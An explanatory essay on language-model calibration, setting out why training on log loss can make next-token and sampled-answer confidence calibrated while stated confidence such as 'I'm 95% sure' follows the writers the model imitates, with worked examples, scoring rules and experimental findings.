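# Why calibrated next-token probabilities need not yield calibrated verbalized confidence

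## Calibration and the ways to read a language model's confidence

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. A language model can assign accurate probabilities to the next word of a text and still write "I'm 95% sure" beside answers that are usually wrong. Why doesn't the training that makes those probabilities accurate also make the written percentage accurate?

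### Four readings of one answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are its output distribution. The software generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs.

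To build an assistant, developers first train a base model to predict a large body of text, using a penalty for poor predictions called log loss. The base model only continues documents, in the style of whatever kind of writer the context suggests. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training it on example dialogues, human preferences between answers, or rewards. Post-trained models usually receive input in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's.

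Suppose someone asks such a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra. How confident is it? At least four numbers could serve as the reply, and they need not agree. (The figures that follow are invented.)

The answer probability is easiest to see in a multiple-choice version of the question. The prompt lists Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne under the letters A, B and C and ends with the word "Answer:". The experimenter then reads the probability of the letter B, say 0.70, from the output distribution. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used this lettered format and stressed that the options must be visible, because otherwise the probability is spread over different wordings of the same answer. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each taken given the tokens before it. "Canberra",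 "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" therefore get separate values, and no single one of them measures confidence in Canberra. The product also shrinks as strings get longer, so four tokens at 0.9 each give only about 0.66. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a common correction for length, which takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens.

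Sampled agreement measures confidence in an answer regardless of its wording. The experimenter asks the model the bare question twenty times, groups the replies by meaning and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If 13 replies name Canberra, however they phrase it, the confidence is 0.65. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call this semantic confidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, and use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer before counting. With enough samples, the share approaches the total probability of all strings that mean Canberra.

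P(True) uses a new prompt that shows the model the question and a proposed answer, then offers two options, True and False. The experimenter reads off the probability of the True option, say 0.80. Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method so that a model could evaluate its own samples. Answer probability and sampled agreement both concern which answer the model would produce, whereas P(True) concerns an answer already in the prompt, which a person could have written.

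To measure stated confidence, researchers ask the model how sure it is and record its answer, such as "95%". In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ask for a percentage from 0 to 100 in one version of the prompt. In another, they offer seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and convert them to evenly spaced values, so "somewhat high" counts as 0.67.

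A language model generates its stated confidence by sampling, like any other text. When it is about to write the percentage, its output distribution might give 0.5 to "95", 0.3 to "90" and 0.1 to "80". These are the probabilities that each number comes next in the text, not the probability that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Which of these readings a user can obtain depends on what the developer exposes. Anyone in a chat window can ask for stated confidence, or measure sampled agreement by repeating the question. Answer probability and P(True) require the output distribution. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, expose it in full, as O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* explains, while commercial services restrict it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra and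 GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents a way to reach Claude through OpenAI's software, states that such requests are ignored and that the result field is always empty. This interface also returns only one answer per request, so measuring sampled agreement there takes repeated calls. For some of the strongest models, outsiders can therefore obtain only stated confidence and sampled agreement.

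### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

A set of confidence values is calibrated if, among the answers given with confidence p, a fraction p are right. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office on what this means for rain forecasts. Over a long run of days with an 80% forecast, rain should fall on about 80% of them, so one dry day does not make the forecast wrong. Checking calibration therefore requires a collection of answers.

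Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort answers into bins of similar confidence and plot each bin's accuracy (vertical axis) against its average confidence (horizontal axis). The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated, below it where the model is overconfident, and above it where the model is underconfident.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the picture into one number by averaging the distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

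ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Take ten answers, four at confidence 0.4 and six at 0.9, in two bins.

| Bin | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.30. Zero would be perfect.

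ECE depends on the choice of bins, sometimes heavily. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.6 confidence, of which eight are right, and ten at 0.9, of which seven are right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, the ECE is 0.20. With all twenty answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. Published studies also differ in how they set the bins and which predictions they count. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins and, on multiple-choice questions, count only the most likely option. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and count the confidence given to every option, including the wrong ones. ECE figures from the two set-ups are therefore not directly comparable.

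The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (An older convention sums over all the possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, which doubles the figure in the two-outcome case.) If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the forecaster reports s, the expected penalty works out as

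(s − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is smallest when s = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but ECE is not. A forecaster who knows only that 40% of the answers in a set are right can assign 40% to every answer and get an ECE of zero, the best possible score.

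For the ten answers in the table, the Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by writing 50% every time. Silva Filho and colleagues show how to split such a score into two parts. Here, 0.105 is calibration loss, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and 0.225 is refinement loss, which arises because right and wrong answers share the same confidence value. Recalibration could remove the calibration loss but not the refinement loss, because changing 0.9 to 0.5 would not separate the three right answers in that bin from the three wrong ones.

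Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance performance is 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

A model's confidence can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated. For example, a model might state 99% confidence in five answers that are all right and 95% in five that are all wrong. Its AUROC is 1, and a user who learned to distrust anything below 97% would make no mistakes. But its average confidence is 97% and its accuracy is 50%, so a user who took the numbers literally would accept five wrong answers as nearly certain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva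 and Matias, 2026) gives the converse case of a model that reports 0.6 for everything and is right 60% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Matching the facts and matching the model

A model's stated confidence can fail because the model has no usable signal of its own uncertainty, or because it has one but states something else. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that measurements of stated confidence conflate these two failures. Comparing stated confidence with accuracy does not tell them apart, so one has to compare it with the model's own uncertainty. Agreement between stated confidence and that uncertainty is called faithfulness.

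*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) measures how closely a response's wording matches the model's confidence, using a definition of faithfulness that later work has adopted. The paper splits a response into assertions and scores each from 0 to 1 on decisiveness (how sure the wording sounds) and intrinsic confidence (how sure the model is). Faithfulness is 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two scores. *MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example of a response that calls Obama an American politician, "possibly born in 1961". Suppose the first assertion scores 1.0 on both scales, while the birth year scores 0.5 for decisiveness and 0.9 for intrinsic confidence. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, so faithfulness is 0.8. Unnecessary hedging lowers the score here, and flatly asserting something the model is unsure about would also lower it.

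*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls the same property "faithful calibration". The name is confusing because a model can have either faithfulness or calibration without the other.

Suppose a model gives the same answer in 90% of its samples on each of 100 questions, writes "90%" every time, and is right on 60. Its stated confidence is perfectly faithful to its sampled agreement but 30 points higher than its accuracy. Yona and colleagues call errors like these "honest mistakes", and only more knowledge will fix them.

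Suppose a model answers 200 questions and writes "60%" beside every answer. On half of them its sampled agreement is 0.95, and 95 of those 100 answers are right. On the other half its sampled agreement is 0.25, and 25 are right. Overall, 120 of the 200 answers are correct, or 60%, so the stated confidence has an ECE of zero. But it is 35 points away from the model's own uncertainty on every question, so its faithfulness is 0.65. The model's sampled agreement is calibrated and informative, but a reader who sees only "60%" can't tell which answers are more likely to be right.

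If the second model had reported its sampled agreement as its confidence, its stated confidence would have been calibrated too. Faithfulness matters to the puzzle of the 95% because, when a model's internal confidence is already calibrated, a badly calibrated statement has to come from a mismatch between the two. Yona and colleagues argue that this mismatch should be fixable in principle, because the model needs only its own internal state to fix it, with no further facts about the world.

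The formula makes the model's own uncertainty look better defined than it is. Yona and colleagues define it by the chance that the model would give a conflicting answer if asked again, which is close to sampled agreement, but a researcher could use P(True) instead. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cautions that different estimators can give different verdicts on the same text, and that there may be no single internal signal for the words to match. In the Canberra example, the stated 95% is 30 points above sampled agreement but only 15 above P(True).

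## What training on log loss makes calibrated

Developers train a base model on existing text. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token. The penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 nats for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average penalty.

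### The best prediction is the frequency in the text

Take one context, and let q(w) be the probability that token w follows it in the kind of text the model trains on. (Long contexts rarely occur twice, so in practice the model has to estimate q from similar ones.) If the model gives w the probability p(w), its expected loss in this context is

L(p) = −Σ q(w) ln p(w) = −Σ q(w) ln q(w) + Σ q(w) ln [q(w) / p(w)].

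The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is, and no choice of p changes it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, or KL divergence for short. It can't be negative. Since ln x is never more than x − 1,

Σ q(w) ln [p(w) / q(w)] ≤ Σ q(w) [p(w) / q(w) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0,

and flipping the sign gives the claim. Equality holds only if p(w) = q(w) for every token. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule.

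The penalty on any one occasion depends only on the probability given to the token that occurred, but the average penalty depends on the probabilities given to all the tokens that can occur. Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts over three outcomes, (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). When the first outcome occurs, both forecasts receive the same penalty. But if the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the second outcome occurs a fifth of the time, and the average penalty is 0.50 nats for the first forecast and 0.64 for the second.

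The result carries over from tokens to whole passages. A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the token penalties add up to minus the logarithm of the string's probability. A model at the optimum would continue any context with each possible string exactly as often as that string follows that context in the text.

Suppose the context is a question, an answer and the words "My confidence is", and writers continue such passages with "95%" in 60 cases out of 100, "80%" in 30 and "50%" in 10. A model minimizes its average loss, at 0.90 nats, by giving these continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If only half of the answers are right, "50%" is the accurate figure. But a model that gave "50%" a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each would have an average loss of 2.71 nats, and training would push it back towards "95%". The loss is calculated from the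 writers' frequencies and the model's probabilities, without checking whether the answers are right.

Truth can still have an indirect effect, through the writers. If they put "95%" beside right answers more often than beside wrong ones, then q differs between the two kinds of context, and a model that can tell them apart will lower its loss by learning the difference. But it also learns the writers' overconfidence. At the optimum, the model's passages have the same statistics as the writers', so if half the answers that writers marked "95%" were right, half the answers that the model marks "95%" would be right too. The model reproduces factual errors in the same way, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists the replication of false training text among the causes of base-model errors.

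### Calibration short of the optimum

No real model predicts q exactly. Calibration is a much weaker condition, though, and a model can meet it while its predictions are poor. Suppose that on a large group of questions a model gives its answers a probability of 0.7, and 60% of them are right. Its expected log loss on whether an answer is right is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696 nats.

With a probability of 0.6 it would pay

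−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673 nats.

A forecaster who knew which answers were right would have a log loss of zero, so 0.673 is still far from the best possible score. Changing every confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.023 without any knowledge of the subject, but reaching zero would require that knowledge.

*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) makes this observation exact for yes-or-no outcomes. A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing, meaning a rule that replaces each confidence value with another, lowers its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, the event happens with frequency v among the cases with confidence v. The expected loss under a proper scoring rule is then lowest at v, so changing the value can't help. If the predictor isn't calibrated, replacing each value with the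 frequency observed at that value lowers the loss.

Training doesn't search through all possible rules, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved a version for rules that change confidence only gradually, of the kind that a few extra network layers could compute. They measure miscalibration with a smoothed relative of ECE. If this error is ε, the best such rule reduces log loss by at least 2ε² nats and at most 4ε. The error in the example is 0.1, so the reduction must be at least 0.02 nats, and it is actually 0.0226. The lower bound also implies that if gradual rules can reduce the loss by no more than 0.0002 nats, the error is at most 0.01.

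The argument for expecting simple adjustments of a leading model's outputs to reduce its loss very little is informal. Developers work hard to reduce the loss, and if such an adjustment could reduce it noticeably, they would probably have achieved that already through more training or another layer. Błasiok and colleagues caution that this reasoning can fail. Logistic regression, which can only fit an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of its inputs, minimises log loss and can still be badly miscalibrated. In their example, one class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability is 0.5 wherever the two overlap, but the fitted curve slopes through that region, and the model cannot flatten it there.

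The loss also has to be low on new data, not only on the training data. Earlier image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fitted every example. Their low training loss then no longer meant low loss on new images, and many were overconfident. Language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that their training loss is close to their loss on new text.

Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a shorter route that applies directly to a model's distribution over strings. Pick out the set A of strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply all their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. If the model gives A a total probability of a′ and the training text gives it a, the expected loss changes by

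−a ln s + ln (s a′ + 1 − a′).

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is a′ − a. If the model's total differs from the text's, a small change in s lowers the loss, and a large network can easily learn a single scaling factor. The argument compares totals at only one threshold, so it guarantees less than a low ECE would. A model that gives every string the same probability also passes this test, which shows that calibration has little to do with knowledge.

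Calibrated models still make mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues argue that base models have to. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear there exactly once, their theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but its output would then no longer match the training text, and its log loss would rise.

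All of these results concern contexts taken from the training text, whereas a model in use continues text that it has partly written itself. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared base models' log loss on human text with the entropy of their own output, which is the loss a model would expect on text it generates. The models had between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. The two quantities should be equal, and they start out close, but entropy climbs as the output gets longer, while the loss on human text stays level or falls slightly. When a model generates an unusual token, it has to continue from a context unlike most it has seen, and errors build up. On Wikipedia passages and stories, the gap grows almost as fast in larger models as in small ones. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of improvement they observed there, cutting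 the gap tenfold could take ten billion times as much data. Scale helps more on programming problems. The gap has far more room to grow over a long chain of reasoning than in a one-word answer.

### From tokens to meanings

Calibration on each token doesn't obviously imply calibration on an answer that can be worded many ways. To connect the two, Nakkiran and colleagues start with a function B that takes a question and a response and returns a class. For the capital of Australia, B might put "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" in one class and "Sydney" in another. The class with the largest total probability is the model's answer, and that total is its confidence. The share of sampled responses that fall in this class is an estimate of the total.

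A model is B-confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, among the questions where its most probable class has probability v, the reference answer belongs to that class a fraction v of the time. B can be any sorting of responses into a finite number of classes, whether or not the classes reflect meaning. A class counts as correct if it contains the reference answer given in the data. On a trivia set with accurate reference answers, matching the data is the same as being right.

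In the earlier example of a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, 0.7 is now the total probability of all the strings in the top class. We can correct the model by multiplying the probability of each of those strings by 0.643 and then rescaling all probabilities so that they sum to 1. The class now has probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Strings within the class keep their relative proportions, and so do strings outside it, so the correction changes only the part of the loss that depends on whether the answer is in the class. The loss falls by the same 0.0226 nats as before, this time per answer.

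Nakkiran and colleagues consider every correction of this form. Each correction has a function τ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every confidence level v, and it multiplies the probabilities of the strings in the top class by e^τ(v). (The factor 0.643 corresponds to τ = −0.44.) They call a model locally loss-optimal if none of these corrections lowers its expected log loss. They prove (Theorem 7) that a model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if it is locally loss-optimal.

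The proof looks at very small corrections. Let h be 1 when the reference answer falls in the top class and 0 when it doesn't. As a correction grows from zero, the expected loss changes at the rate

E[τ(v) × (v − h)].

If this rate were negative for some τ, a small amount of that correction would lower the loss, and if it were positive, the opposite correction would. Local loss optimality therefore requires the rate to be zero for every τ, which can happen only if the average of h equals v at each level of confidence, and that is the definition of calibration. Conversely, calibration makes the rate zero for every τ. Because log loss is convex in the size of the correction, meaning that its curve bends upwards, a zero rate at the start implies that no correction of any size can lower the loss.

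### What the model has to predict about itself

The theorem treats whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. To become less likely to answer "Canberra", it has to shift its probabilities from the first token onwards, before any answer exists. Theorem 10 gives the exact adjustment. The corrected model multiplies the probability of each candidate token by

1 + (e^τ(v) − 1) × g,

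and rescales. Here g is the probability that the response will end up in the top class if it continues with that token.

Suppose the model's first token in answering the question about Australia could be "Can", "Syd" or "The". After "Can", the response will almost certainly name Canberra, so g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. After "Syd", g is 0, so the factor is 1 and the probability is unchanged before rescaling. "The" could begin a sentence about either city, and if g is 0.7 there, the factor is 0.75. To get these factors right, the model must be able to estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up answering "Canberra", but it doesn't need to know whether that answer is correct.

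This leads to the main prediction of Nakkiran and colleagues, which is that a base model's sampled agreement will be calibrated on questions where the model can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The argument has three steps, some stronger than others.

| Link | Support |
|---|---|
| If the model can predict its own answers, the corrections are easy to learn | Partly proved. A small circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities from v and g. That training would find this circuit is a conjecture. |
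| If the corrections are easy to learn, a base model has already made them | Assumed. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and others proves a related statement about minimising loss over slightly larger networks. |
| If no correction lowers the loss, the model is calibrated | Proved, in both directions (Theorem 7). |

The argument depends mostly on its middle step, which is the same informal assumption as before, that training leaves no easy way to reduce the loss further. This assumption is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be near the global optimum.

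Strictly, the theory predicts calibration only on the distribution that the model trained on, which is broader than a single test set of trivia questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a large and varied training corpus contains enough similar material for the model to behave as if it had trained on each test set, provided it can identify the type of question. They name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as an exception. The text that people write on these questions often disagrees with the reference answers, so matching that text doesn't produce calibration against the truth.

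### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations. The models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranged from about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and included base and post-trained versions. Two of the four datasets are mathematical. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mostly of competition-level problems. The other two, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, consist of factual questions, and those in SimpleQA were chosen because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models.

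Each prompt began with five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematical datasets, after writing out its reasoning (chain-of-thought). For each question, the experimenters drew 50 responses from the unmodified output distribution, measured sampled agreement, and checked the most common answer against the reference answer. They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset.

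Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case. Their calibration differed little between one-word and full-sentence replies, which fits a theory about the meaning of answers rather than their wording. Size also mattered little: models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated despite being much less accurate, and calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy. Earlier studies of answer probability on multiple-choice questions, including that of Kadavath and colleagues, had found that larger models were better calibrated, but that pattern is absent when base models' confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers.

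Chain-of-thought broke the calibration of base models on both mathematical datasets, although they were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately. This is consistent with the theory, because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't predict its final answer before taking them. The base models became underconfident, which is less obvious. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a typical problem reach the right number and the other 40% are spread over various mistakes. The most common answer is then right on almost every problem, so accuracy is close to 100% while confidence stays near 60%.

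A further experiment tested the mechanism. The researchers took five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and gave each a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. Using the original model's own answers, right or wrong, they trained the adapter to read a GSM8K problem and immediately produce the final answers that model would give, in the same proportions and without the intermediate steps. They then compared the adapter's remaining error, measured as a KL divergence, with the original model's calibration error. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter could predict its answers well and poorly calibrated where it couldn't, which was mainly in the chain-of-thought runs. This is good evidence for the theory, because the prediction uses no information about which answers are correct, but it rests on fifteen combinations of model and style, from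 one model family and one dataset.

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence. To separate the effects of different kinds of post-training, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with log loss on example dialogues. The third had gone through the same fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour whichever of two responses people or another model preferred. The loss in DPO is not a proper scoring rule. The DPO version was markedly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

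So changing the loss seems to damage calibration more than changing to a chat format does, at least in this one lineage. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the damage to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, a broader claim than the Mistral comparison supports.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the finding on chain-of-thought. Müller and colleagues collected 685,000 long responses to science and mathematics questions. They sampled ten responses per prompt, some thousands of tokens long, from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and found that sampled agreement stayed well aligned with accuracy. Differences in set-up could account for some of the disagreement between the two studies. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this part of the study, and on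 multiple-choice sets they had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. One of their summary measures, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, would also be high for a model whose confidence was too low throughout, but their calibration plots show good alignment too. The two studies are compatible if chain-of-thought only removes the theory's reason to expect calibration, because sampled agreement could still be calibrated for some models and tasks for reasons other than log loss.

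### From a calibrated frequency to a written number

Suppose a base model answers "Canberra" in 90% of its samples. The theory and the experiments give good reason to think that about 90% of such answers to similar questions are right. We can't infer from this how often responses containing the words "I'm 90% sure" are right, because those words are part of a single sample, and the result is about how often an answer appears across many samples, which an experimenter has to count.

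The theory also applies to written confidence numbers. Because B can sort responses in any way, it can ignore the answer and sort only by the stated confidence, giving the classes "90%", "80%" and so on. If a model is calibrated for this B, then on questions where "90%" is its most likely number and has probability 0.6, the text in the data contains "90%" in 60% of cases. Local loss optimality therefore makes the model accurate about how often people write "90%". The stated confidence is accurate only if 90% of the answers given with it are right, and a correction that brings the model closer to the text need not make that true.

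A model's stated confidence can differ from its sampled agreement even if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer. The mechanism of Nakkiran and colleagues requires the model to have some estimate of how likely it is to say "Canberra", since it couldn't adjust its first token otherwise. A base model with calibrated sampled agreement may therefore have a usable estimate of its confidence when it starts to write. Log loss rewards using that estimate to set the probabilities of "Can" and "Syd", but it rewards writing the estimate down only to the extent that doing so helps predict what a person would have written there. Nakkiran and colleagues did not measure stated confidence in their experiments, and they leave open whether it might become calibrated under some kinds of training.

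## Why stated confidence follows the simulated author

Log loss rewards a model for writing "I'm certain" as often as people would have written it at that point in the text, and that frequency depends on who is writing. A quizmaster reading from a card and a student guessing in an exam can give the same answer to the same question, but the quizmaster is far more likely to sound sure. The model has to estimate from the text alone which of them is writing.

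### A mixture over kinds of author

Sort the writers of the training text into kinds, so that each writer belongs to exactly one. For any such sorting, the rules of probability give

p(phrase | context) = Σₐ p(a | context) × p(phrase | a, context),

where the sum runs over the kinds of author a. The first factor is the probability that an author of kind a wrote the context so far. The second is how often such an author goes on to write the phrase. The simulated author is the kind of writer whose text the model is in effect continuing, and often the context leaves several kinds possible. The formula has no separate term for what the model knows about the question. That knowledge can matter only by improving the model's estimates of the two factors.

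*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a hypothetical encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author, whose beliefs differ. Each article has one author and follows that author's beliefs, so a single article can be coherent even though the encyclopedia contradicts itself. A model trained on the encyclopedia therefore learns to continue an article in line with the beliefs its opening suggests. It can also write like a particular type of author on command.

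*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) uses the same formula to explain why a few examples in a prompt can teach a model a task. Its sum runs over "concepts", such as the usual layout of a short biography, rather than kinds of author. By Bayes' rule, p(*a* | context) is proportional to p(*a*) × p(context | *a*), so each further example multiplies the weight of *a* by how well *a* predicts that example, and the weight of a prediction source that fits badly shrinks roughly exponentially. The paper proves that the right concept dominates the sum after enough examples, provided the concepts are distinct enough. The proof assumes that the model fits its training text exactly and that the text comes from a simple random process called a hidden Markov model. Real text is more complicated, so the result is only a rough guide to how fast a prompt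 works on a real model.

Suppose enthusiasts add "I'm certain" to 90% of their answers and archivists to 20%, and the context makes both kinds of writer equally likely. The probability of the phrase is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Now suppose the prompt also includes three earlier answers by the same writer, none with the phrase. An enthusiast would omit it all three times with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, an archivist with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The probability that the writer is an archivist therefore rises to 99.8%. This lowers the probability of "I'm certain" in the fourth answer to 0.20, even though the earlier answers gave the model no information about the fourth question.

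How confident a writer sounds also depends on their role in the conversation. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found that "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared less than half as often in answers as in questions on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

### Certain nine times in ten, right once

Suppose people post the birth years of minor historical figures on a website. Every poster has looked up the year, so the years are right, and 90% add "I'm certain". The model can narrow one obscure bishop's birth year to ten candidates but has no reason to prefer any of them.

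The model's best prediction gives each year a probability of 0.1 and the phrase "I'm certain" a probability of 0.9. Both probabilities are calibrated because, over many such figures, a year given a probability of 0.1 is posted a tenth of the time, and the phrase follows nine tenths of the time. But when the model writes a post, it picks one of the ten years at random and then adds "I'm certain" nine times out of ten. Of 1,000 answers, about 900 include the phrase, and about 90 of those are right.

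If the model wrote "I'm certain" only 10% of the time, to match its accuracy, its average loss on the phrase would rise from 0.33 to 2.08 nats. An experimenter who repeated the question would soon notice the model's uncertainty, because its answers would be spread across all ten candidate years, though most would still include "I'm certain."

Every answer the posters mark "I'm certain" is right, because looking up the year in a reference book gave them both the answer and their certainty. The model has learned how often they express certainty, but it hasn't learned the year. It is therefore calibrated but well short of optimal, since an optimal model would give the true year a probability of 1.

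*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses a smaller version of the problem. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of these games, which show the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens a box, the model correctly predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert never opens the wrong box.

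Now the model plays in the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then makes the same calculation as before and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model treats its own choice as evidence of what an expert knew, but no expert made the choice. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention from outside the recorded process, which gives no information about where the prize is, so the probability stays at 0.5.

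A birth year is likewise good evidence that somebody looked it up if a poster typed it, but no evidence of that if the model drew it from ten candidates, even though the text is the same. The delusion does little harm when the context already reveals what the expert knew, which for a language model corresponds to a question it can answer. Ortega and colleagues also show that supervised training can teach a model to treat its own actions as interventions, but this requires a different error signal from ordinary prediction.

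### When the model knows as much as its authors, or more

If the model learned the bishop's birth year and fitted the website's text perfectly, it would be right as often as the posters are when they say "I'm certain", whether they are well or poorly calibrated.

A model can also sound too unsure. Suppose 60% of the posters on a geography forum name the right city, the rest name dozens of different wrong ones, and all of them add "about 60% sure". The posters are calibrated, and so is a model that matches their text and samples from it, because it also names the right city 60% of the time. But if the software always takes the most probable answer instead of sampling, the model gets nearly every question right and still adds "about 60% sure". That number describes one poster's knowledge, which is less than the knowledge of the forum as a whole. Post-training that rewarded correct answers but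 left the confidence wording unchanged would have the same effect.

### Authors who hedge on hard questions

The posters in the birth-year example are equally sure about every year, but real writers hedge more on hard questions. A model can learn to recognise those questions, so the confidence it states may be related to whether its answer is correct.

If a model copies how often authors express certainty, its stated confidence would track its accuracy to some extent. Suppose it answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. Authors write "I'm certain" on 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, while the model answers 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones correctly. The model would be expected to write "I'm certain" 155 times but give only 110 correct answers.

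| Questions | Answers with "I'm certain" | Right | Answers without it | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95 | 85.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Hard | 60 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 155 | 97.5 | 45 | 12.5 |

Answers that include the phrase "I'm certain" are right 63% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The phrase is informative, but a reader who took it literally would be wrong about more than a third of the answers that include it.

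The phrase also conveys much less than the model could have. It ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62, whereas labelling each question "easy" or "hard" would give 0.85. The model has to distinguish easy from hard questions to predict the phrase at the right rates, but the phrase blurs that distinction because the authors write "I'm certain" on most hard questions too.

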